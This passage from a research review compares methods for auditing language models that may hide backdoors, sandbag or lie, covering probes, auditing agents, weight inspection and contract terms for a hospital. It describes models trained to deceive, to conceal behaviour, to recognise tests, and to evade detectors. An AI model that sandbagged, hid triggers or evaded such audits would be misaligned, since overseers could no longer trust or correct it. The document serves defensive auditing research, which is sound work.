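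In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
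| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. After the second, they were right about Cedar and Maple but had wrongly dropped their suspicion of Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the figures are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90 per cent for every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent for every honest one.

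The black-box methods failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing odd. The honest models also looked suspicious. The auditors expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so they were 95 per cent sure it was dishonest, even though it was a copy of the model they were using as their standard of honesty. Changing the prompt was no more helpful, because it often raised the scores of honest models as much as Cedar's.

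The probes were more accurate than the auditors realised. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and Maple's scores looked suspicious until a later analysis compared them with a broader sample of ordinary chat. The auditors' own checks showed that the probes did not work at all on Oak. The auditors could not reliably tell true alarms from false ones, so they based most of their conclusions on transcripts and prompting.

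Training was the most effective method. When the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution to a test question, repeated many times, its scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been underperforming. They ran out of time to try this on the security exercises, where a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But honest models can also learn from an example. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the trusted model gained 10 on a reasoning test.

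Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, but removal may be enough for a recipient who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Detection rates can't be estimated from one team of auditors and so few models.

### The broadest comparison

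Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others appear only in certain situations. One makes the model favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes it give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training had the model imitate evasive answers, and the stricter version also penalised confessions.

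The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the black-box tools change the format of the prompt. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the next user message, and prefilling sets the first words of the model's answer. Each tool also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote many different prompts. The table shows some of the average success rates.

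| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (inspection) | 22.3% |

The inspection tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations to make the model more candid. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. On models with the stricter training, the agent was on average slightly less successful with inspection tools than with chat alone. No tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage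 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

The black-box tools succeed partly because they bring out memorised training material, much as Microsoft's scanner does. When the agent had the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers write the user's message, the model wrote messages from fictional users who worked there. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With scaffolded user sampling, it identified this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts against the models with milder training. No inspection tool helped. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens all read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered any activations related to a user's employer.

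The agent also made poor use of what the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

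Inspection did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an autoencoder and 14 with an oracle. Even here, it did slightly better with two of the scaffolded black-box tools, identifying the behaviour 15 times with each.

These results are a good reason to try scaffolded prompting before buying expensive inspection, but they don't show that holding the weights is useless. To make the model continue raw text or write the user's message, an auditor needs to control the exact prompt format, which an API may not allow. An auditor with the weights has that control, and so can benefit from them without reading any activations.

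*AuditBench* also leaves out comparison with the base model, which helped the agent far more than chat did in experiments by Minder and colleagues. But most of their models were trained only on narrow data, while half the training conversations in *AuditBench* were ordinary ones, which probably makes any trace fainter. The benchmark doesn't include clean models either, so its success rates don't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, which could be often with ten guesses per audit.

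### Teaching a model to report on itself

A recipient who can train the model may also try to make it more honest before questioning it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

They next gave the model long tasks with instructions it was told to keep confidential, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address. Without the fine-tuning, the model denied having a hidden objective. With it, the model nearly always admitted to one, and falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of cases where none existed. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, because starting with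 an open one led to more denials.

The secret instructions were in the system prompt, though, where a recipient could read them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to disclose its instructions, which is probably easier than disclosing what training has done to its weights. There is some evidence that models can disclose the effects of training too, since many of the *AuditBench* models confessed readily before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. But a hostile provider could also train a model not to confess.

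### A public puzzle with very large models

Most of the open models in these experiments had 70 billion weights or fewer. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle using three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a participant, says that planting the backdoors apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours. Participants received the weights, a smaller warm-up model and access to an API that returned both answers and activations. They needed the API because an ordinary user can't run models of this size.

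Another participant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the official solution for one large model. That model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, written with the letter O and full stops. The model responded by working out the next position. The warm-up model's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi.

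Participants also found strange behaviour that Jane Street had not intended as a backdoor, including jailbreak-like answers and passages in German. The participant who reported this found none of the official triggers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that white-box methods cracked some of the models after attempts using prompts and activations had failed.

These are individual accounts, and the puzzle was not a controlled comparison of different kinds of access. They do show that access to weights and activations doesn't guarantee success, and that an auditor can find plenty of odd behaviour without finding what someone planted.

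### Measuring unspoken test recognition

Auditors with any level of access may get misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 does so. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, used the natural language autoencoder to generate an explanation for each token, and counted a response as a case of detection if any of its explanations referred to a test.

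Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model recognised the test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. The rate was 16 per cent in a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test, and below 1 per cent in ordinary use of Claude. It exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

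The measure generally changed as expected. It rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards recognising a test, and fell when they steered the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, it fell or stayed the same in every one.

The percentages are less reliable. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool found less suspicion than the model openly expressed. The rule of counting a response if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test is also arbitrary. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would wrongly count about 5 per cent of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, and do not claim that it gives the true rate of recognition.

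A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, which strengthens the case for realistic test prompts that the recipient keeps private. Recognising a test is not misconduct, since the model may just remember a famous benchmark.

### Planted and unplanted behaviours

Most of this evidence comes from planted behaviours, because researchers can grade an auditor only if they know the right answer. Planted behaviours are the right thing to study for a recipient worried about a hostile provider, but the experimenters may not have tried as hard to hide them as an attacker would. Taylor and colleagues did not allow their first team to train models against probes or other inspection methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only against confession. A determined provider might train a model against both inspection and confession.

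The results of these games are harder to apply to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges gradually during ordinary training, so the games may make auditing look easier than it is. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why unplanted behaviour might sometimes be easier to find. A model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to may reason about this in writing, where an auditor can read it, whereas their sandbagging models had no need to.

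One fault that nobody planted appeared in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Inspection helped to explain the fault, but the fault was already visible in the model's answers, and Anthropic could confirm the cause in its own training data. Someone looking for a hidden fault in an untrusted provider's model would probably have neither advantage.

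## When does activation inspection fail?

Inspection requires access to the model's activations. A customer who uses the model through an API can get them only from the provider, which is the party under suspicion.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied one way a developer might cheat an auditor, by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and let a probe see progressively more of their internals. When the probe saw only the final yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the classifier's raw score and its three hidden layers raised this to roughly 0.7 on average. The developer in this experiment supplied genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake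 than a single answer, but a dishonest provider would still have a reason to fake them.

Inspecting the weights doesn't fully solve the problem if the provider then runs the model, because the customer can't hash the weights on the provider's server to check that they match the inspected copy. Sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers would soon expose a completely different model. But it would probably miss a version that differs only when a trigger is present, because the prompts, like those in ordinary tests, are unlikely to contain the trigger.

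Outside experts may not learn much more. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### Probes and unfamiliar lies

A recipient who has the weights can run a probe, but must first train it on examples, which may not resemble the misconduct the provider intended. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test how well lie detectors work despite such differences. It contains seven sets of lies and honest answers, 72,863 in total, generated by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie.

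*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance on most of the test sets, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers. In the hardest set, models falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On these denials, one probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Another probe, trained in the same way at the model's middle layer, ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the 1 per cent threshold.

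These lies are hard to detect because an honest model may use the same words. On Llama, the sentence "I do not know the answer." occurred as a lie 78 times and as an honest answer 112 times. Al Zami and colleagues tried directions based on role-play, which contrast deceptive characters with honest ones. The three main directions appeared to help mostly because they tracked the wording of a denial. When only identical sentences were compared, they did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. A direction that contrasted questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer worked better, but it failed on one of the four models. Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model when the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers.

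Goyal and colleagues trained probes on one set from the benchmark, in which a prompt tells the model to lie, and tested them on three other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. When models lied by choosing a wrong answer to a harmful question, the probes for Llama and Mistral performed at chance. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe learned more about the instruction to lie without learning more about lying itself.

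Probes can also learn other shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests in which the truth conflicts with a cue that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". A probe that has learned to recognise obedience will score the wrong answer higher. In another test, the truth conflicts with the more probable answer, and in the third, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers that broke the instructions, so better training data can remove at least some of these errors.

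### Lies that come from training

An untrusted provider would build a lie into the weights, whereas most lies in these experiments come from a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute compared the two kinds of lie. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion weights into 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. Each model acknowledged its behaviour in its written reasoning but denied it in its answers.

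The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
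| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that trained lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary chat, and that threshold no longer separated the lies from the honest answers. A recipient would have the same problem, because choosing a better threshold requires examples of the provider's lies.

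A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, evidence that a hostile provider has no reason to leave in place.

Cooney and colleagues also repeated the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more in the original paper.

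Even careful tests of a deception detector depend on correctly labelled lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that lies while playing a secret agent may just be writing fiction. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it seemed to believe them, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. Gemma gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses, but then openly explained that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan.

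Smith and colleagues think two remedies are useful but incomplete. One is to look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. The other is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning, but this misses any deception that the model doesn't write down.

This labelling problem matters less for a recipient worried about a backdoor than for research on scheming models. Researchers can label code as insecure without determining what the model believes or whether it intended to deceive anyone. Labels become a problem when the recipient questions the model about itself and relies on a probe to judge the answers.

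The best evidence that probes can do this comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources and trained larger probes that read six layers at once. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. Their best probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. The test used the same kind of trained liar that had defeated earlier probes, so poor transfer is probably not an inherent limit of probes.

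The same approach worked on agents that carried out a hidden side task while doing legitimate work. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two simulated environments, slightly better than the best language models that read the agents' actions. But these agents had been told to do the side task, so it is still unclear whether the probes would catch an action that a provider had trained into the weights, such as the marker line in kernel code. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training data is artificial.

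### How many alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent may be acceptable when someone is questioning one suspicious model. It is a greater problem when screening many models, most of which are clean. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on only 13 clean models. The largest false-alarm rate \(q_0\) compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

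\[
(1-q_0)^{13} = 0.05, \qquad q_0 = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206 .
\]

So the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. (The rule of three would give 23 per cent, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

Suppose a company scans 1,000 checkpoints, 10 of which have a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, the same rate as for backdoors with a fixed reply.

| | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 20.6% |
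|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | about 9 | about 9 |
| Clean models flagged | about 10 | about 204 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 4% |
| Share of passed models with a backdoor | 0.12% | 0.15% |

At the lower rate, the company has 19 models to investigate, and nearly half are backdoored. At the higher rate, it has about 213, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously before they reach a backdoored model. Thirteen clean models are too few to show which rate the company should expect. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 per cent, the scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without raising an alarm.

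The assumption of 10 backdoored models in 1,000 is illustrative, since nobody knows the real proportion. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, only about 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct, even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Thirty-six detections in 41 models are compatible with a true rate between roughly 74 and 95 per cent. That range assumes independent trials, but twelve of the models were versions of Phi-4-mini trained to do the same thing with different fine-tuning methods and random seeds.

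Other detectors have been tested in even smaller trials. The corrected version of Khilar's weight statistic flagged none of six clean models, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. Combining methods may catch more backdoors, but it also produces more false alarms. If ten methods each independently flag 5 per cent of clean models, 40 per cent of clean models will be flagged by at least one.

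### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behaviour

After a correct alarm, a recipient may hope to repair the model by deleting whatever the detector found. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) show why this can fail in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of models trained mainly on English and French. These models switch from English to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after a similar phrase. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every trigger and on nothing else.

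They then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour. In one test, they deleted selected features while the model processed a triggered prompt and checked whether it still changed language. In the other, they added a feature to prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model changed language.

In the model with 8 billion weights, an autoencoder trained on the output of an attention layer had a feature that detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score. But deleting the selected attention features did not reduce the language switching, and adding one produced French in at most 1 per cent of cases. Deleting features from the residual stream at the same depth, however, cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one produced French on 89 per cent of ordinary prompts. The attention feature apparently responds to the trigger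 but does not pass on the signal that changes the language.

An attention feature like this would still make a good monitor but would not help repair the model. Khilar's weight statistic has a similar limitation. When Khilar restored all the weights used to compute the statistic to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

Inspection can also mistake an ordinary feature for part of a backdoor, because ordinary features can control behaviour too. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the triggers, as a recipient who doesn't know the trigger would have to do. One autoencoder had a feature that made the model write French on 91 per cent of ordinary prompts, but such a feature would be unremarkable in any model that knows French. This autoencoder also copied the activations imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the model's activations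 with the copies, before deleting anything, the trigger produced French in only 16 per cent of cases, so the autoencoder would have hidden most of the backdoor's effect from anyone using it to study the model.

### Size and cost

Researchers have tested most methods for finding planted behaviour on fairly small models. By mid-2026, some open models had about a trillion weights, roughly 70 times as many as the largest model used to test Microsoft's scanner.

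| Method | Weights in the largest model tested |
|---|---|
| Khilar's weight statistic | 0.5 billion |
| Model diffing by Petrowitsch and colleagues | 4 billion |
| Activation-matched finetuning | 9 billion |
| Microsoft's scanner | 14 billion |
| Lie detectors of Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | 27 billion |
| Activation differences by Minder and colleagues | 32 billion |
| Auditing tools of Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion |
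| Sabotage probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues | at least 397 billion |
| Lie detectors of Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | 1,000 billion |

Larger models are not necessarily harder to inspect. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models and found that all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report better results on larger models. Weight analysis, however, seems to work less well as models grow. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a research programme on tampered models, that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

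Neither trend shows how well inspection would find a planted trigger in a model with a trillion weights. Prompted lies are easier to detect, and all the models trained to lie in the study by Cooney and colleagues had 27 billion weights.

Running the suspect model takes most of the computing resources, and the probe takes very little. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC for lies by at most 0.035 when there was plenty of data. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 12 of the 180-gigabyte processors that Antoun and colleagues used. Microsoft's scanner would then have to generate 510 texts and test the candidate triggers. Activation-matched finetuning also requires training a second model, which takes considerably more memory than running one.

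Sparse autoencoders can become impractical well before that size. Antoun and colleagues trained each of their main autoencoders on 4 billion tokens. They also tried to train autoencoders for the Gaperon model with 24 billion weights, but training did not converge reliably and the cost limited further attempts. Attackers can spend much less, as Mada did.

### Why a clean inspection proves less than an alarm

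If the inspection raises an alarm and produces a candidate trigger, the recipient can test it by putting the trigger into a prompt. If the model then writes insecure code, the alarm is confirmed, whatever the scanner's false-alarm rate. An alarm that nobody can confirm this way remains a suspicion, and a weak one if the scanner often flags clean models. An inspection that finds nothing gives the recipient no trigger to test, so its result can't be checked in the same way.

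By Kaur's formula, the weight of a clean result depends mainly on the detection rate \(q_1\), as long as false alarms are rare. The false-alarm rate \(q_0\) matters much more when the inspection raises an alarm, because an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by \(q_1/q_0\). Anyone with enough clean models can estimate \(q_0\), but \(q_1\) is harder to estimate because it depends on the backdoor, and the provider can choose one unlike those in published tests.

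Suppose a scanner has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and detects 88 per cent of the backdoors in published tests, but only 20 per cent of the kind this provider uses. An alarm still multiplies the odds that the model has a backdoor by 20. A clean result lowers those odds by only about a fifth, but someone relying on the published rate would think it had lowered them by about seven-eighths.

An informed provider may be able to reduce \(q_1\) further, because training a model against a known detector can stop the detector from flagging it. Such training removed the signal from Khilar's statistic without weakening the backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues found that evading their method did weaken it. For the special networks in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, a clean result leaves the odds of a backdoor almost unchanged.

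## What should be required before high-stakes use?

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries, including the medicines and doses a patient takes home. A provider offers one it has fine-tuned from a public model with 8 billion weights. The hospital cannot check the provider's intentions. It worries that the model could make ordinary mistakes, leave out an allergy when a patient's record contains a certain phrase, or subtly favour one company's drugs.

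At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre processor. Researchers have tried most inspection methods on models at least this large, so what the hospital can learn depends mainly on what the provider hands over.

### One model at four levels of access

The table lists the checks in the order the hospital should run them. Those that take the least effort generally come first, because any one of them may be enough to reject the model. Each row adds to the checks above it.

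| The hospital receives | Checks, in order | A clean result makes these less likely | It leaves these as likely as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test a random sample of past cases; search for likely triggers; repeat a private set of prompts regularly | Frequent mistakes on ordinary cases; visible misconduct on common kinds of case | A secret phrase; a future date; a different model behind the API after the test |
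| Weights | Before running the file, check its signature and scan it for malicious code; then scan the model for leaked triggers | Tampering in transit; a fixed trigger phrase that the model has memorised | A trigger that is a topic or situation; a phrase too rare in training to leak |
| Weights and base model | Subtract the weights; compare activations on unrelated text; train a clean copy to imitate the model and look for prompts where it fails | Edits to a few neurons; narrow training on an unexpected subject; some topic triggers | Behaviour inherited from the base model; behaviour trained to evade these methods |
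| Weights, base model and training data | Search the data; run an auditing agent on the data and both models; repeat the training | Planted examples in the disclosed data | Examples that the provider withheld; behaviour inherited from the base model |

Even the top row is useful. If the hospital draws 3,000 past cases at random and clinicians find no serious error, the failure rate on such cases is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But patient records include referral letters and messages from patients, so many outsiders could put a trigger phrase into a record.

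A numerical example shows why the last column matters. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase at 2 per cent, and the chance of one triggered by a certain kind of patient also at 2 per cent. Microsoft's scanner detected 10 of 12 backdoored models made from Llama 3.1 8B. If it finds nothing in the hospital's model, the chance of a fixed-phrase backdoor falls to about 0.3 per cent. The chance of a patient-triggered one stays at 2 per cent, because the scanner looks for recurring strings. The total risk falls from 4 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. This estimate is generous to the scanner, because those 12 models gave a fixed reply, which is easier to detect than an omitted allergy.

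Activation-matched finetuning, which needs the provider's weights and a clean public model, is better suited to detecting the preference for one company's drugs. The hospital could write prompts about many kinds of patient and see where the clean model fails to imitate the provider's model.

If the hospital has the training data, it can repeat the fine-tuning itself and use the resulting model instead of the provider's. Any examples the provider withheld cannot affect this model, because it was not trained on them. Retraining should be affordable for a model with 8 billion weights, although a large medical dataset would cost more than the $30 that Mada spent on his kernel models. The retrained model is also a better reference than the base model for finding what the provider's version does differently. If the retrained model performs noticeably worse than the provider's, the provider has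 probably left something out, though it may only be a training setting.

### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors access to more than a model's outputs. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. Besides black-box and white-box access, the paper describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

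Some objections to black-box audits don't involve triggers. An auditor who only sends queries cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a filter could hide a fault in the model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the fault. A language model's explanation of a decision also often doesn't match how the model reached it.

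White-box access allows stronger attacks, such as changing the activations directly, which may produce failures that are hard to find by varying the text. Casper and colleagues also hope that inspection can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. For example, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably won't flatter the user by adapting its answers to their politics. The hospital could look for signs of a patient's insurer in the same way. This reasoning is sound but will seldom apply, because a capable model's activations usually encode any fact that the prompt states plainly. Even if one classifier fails to find the fact, another may succeed.

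Later experiments support the demand for access to the weights more clearly than they support the hopes for interpretability. In the auditing games of Sheshadri and colleagues, the tools that worked best relied on control over the prompt format, which comes with access to the weights, but they did not read activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because queries are easy to repeat, work for any kind of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. Its claim that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too optimistic if the model recognises tests or the provider swaps models. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough to approve a model for use in a hospital.

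Providers who refuse further access usually worry that their trade secrets will leak, or that leaked weights will help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal remedies. An API could let auditors run any analysis without copying the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. Some results could still allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues also suggest a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

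Auditors can also work at the provider's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can bind auditors to confidentiality and independence, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

For the hospital, a remote API is the weakest of these remedies, because the suspected provider would control the activations it returns. An on-site inspection is better, provided the auditor loads the model file and records its hash, and the hospital later runs the same file. Misuse is less of a concern here than for a leading commercial model, since anyone can already download the base model. Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, because the fine-tuning is the provider's product.

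### What the rules ask for

A law can require a model to be audited without specifying what the auditor may see. Casper and colleagues noted that calls for audits often left the form of access open, and that in January 2024 there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits. They discussed rules and frameworks including New York City's bias audits of automated hiring tools, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

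That survey is too old to show whether any law, standard or procurement rule requires inspection of a model's internals in late 2026. The hospital needs current legal advice for its own country, and should ask whether each rule specifies the level of access. Testing outputs alone could probably satisfy a rule that requires only "testing". The hospital can still demand more in its contract.

### What to put in the contract

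The contract should name the exact base model and version, so that the hospital can download its own copy from the original publisher. It should also require a digital signature on every set of weights, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature makes it hard for the provider to deny later that it supplied the file, but it does not show that the model is free of backdoors.

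The provider should disclose the training data along with the code and settings. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months choosing these settings, so repeating the training without them could fail even if the provider was honest. Medical training data may contain patient records that the provider isn't allowed to share. In that case, an auditor may have to examine the data and repeat the training at the provider's site.

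The right to inspect should expressly allow the hospital, or an auditor it appoints, to read activations, change the weights and train the model further. It should cover the first version delivered and every update.

### What the training data adds

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much seeing the training data helps an auditor. In their study, the provider checks customers who fine-tune its models through an API, which is the reverse of the hospital's situation. They fine-tuned OpenAI models in eight malicious and five harmless ways. Every example in the malicious datasets looked harmless by itself. Some of these datasets taught the model to answer dangerous requests in a cipher, one taught it to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and another confined the attack to 1 per cent of the data.

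An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each fine-tuned model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates.

| The agent could use | 1% false alarms | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.6% |
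| The training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All of these adapted tools, plus summaries of the data and Python | 56.2% | 6.2% |

The training data helped mainly because it showed the agent what to try. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got a harmful answer. It also read a backdoor's trigger in the data and confirmed that the trigger worked, and it didn't need activations for either finding.

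The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks in the table, because one per cent means a single alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. With all the tools, raising the threshold enough to avoid that alarm reduced detection from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent. Some alarms were understandable, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

Combining several audits gave steadier results. A single audit that used only data and questions caught 5.6 per cent of attacks. When a second agent reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, it caught 49.4 per cent without a false alarm. The hospital should therefore pay for repeated audits.

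The hospital should also expect lower detection rates than these. It sees only the data the provider discloses, whereas a company that runs the training can see all of it. The attacks were all designed to obtain harmful answers, not wrong doses. The agent did worst on a model trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model. Those sequences contained no visible hint of the attack. If the provider's disclosed data hid an attack in the same way, a model the hospital retrained on that data could acquire the same fault.

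### Checking that the provider used the hospital's data

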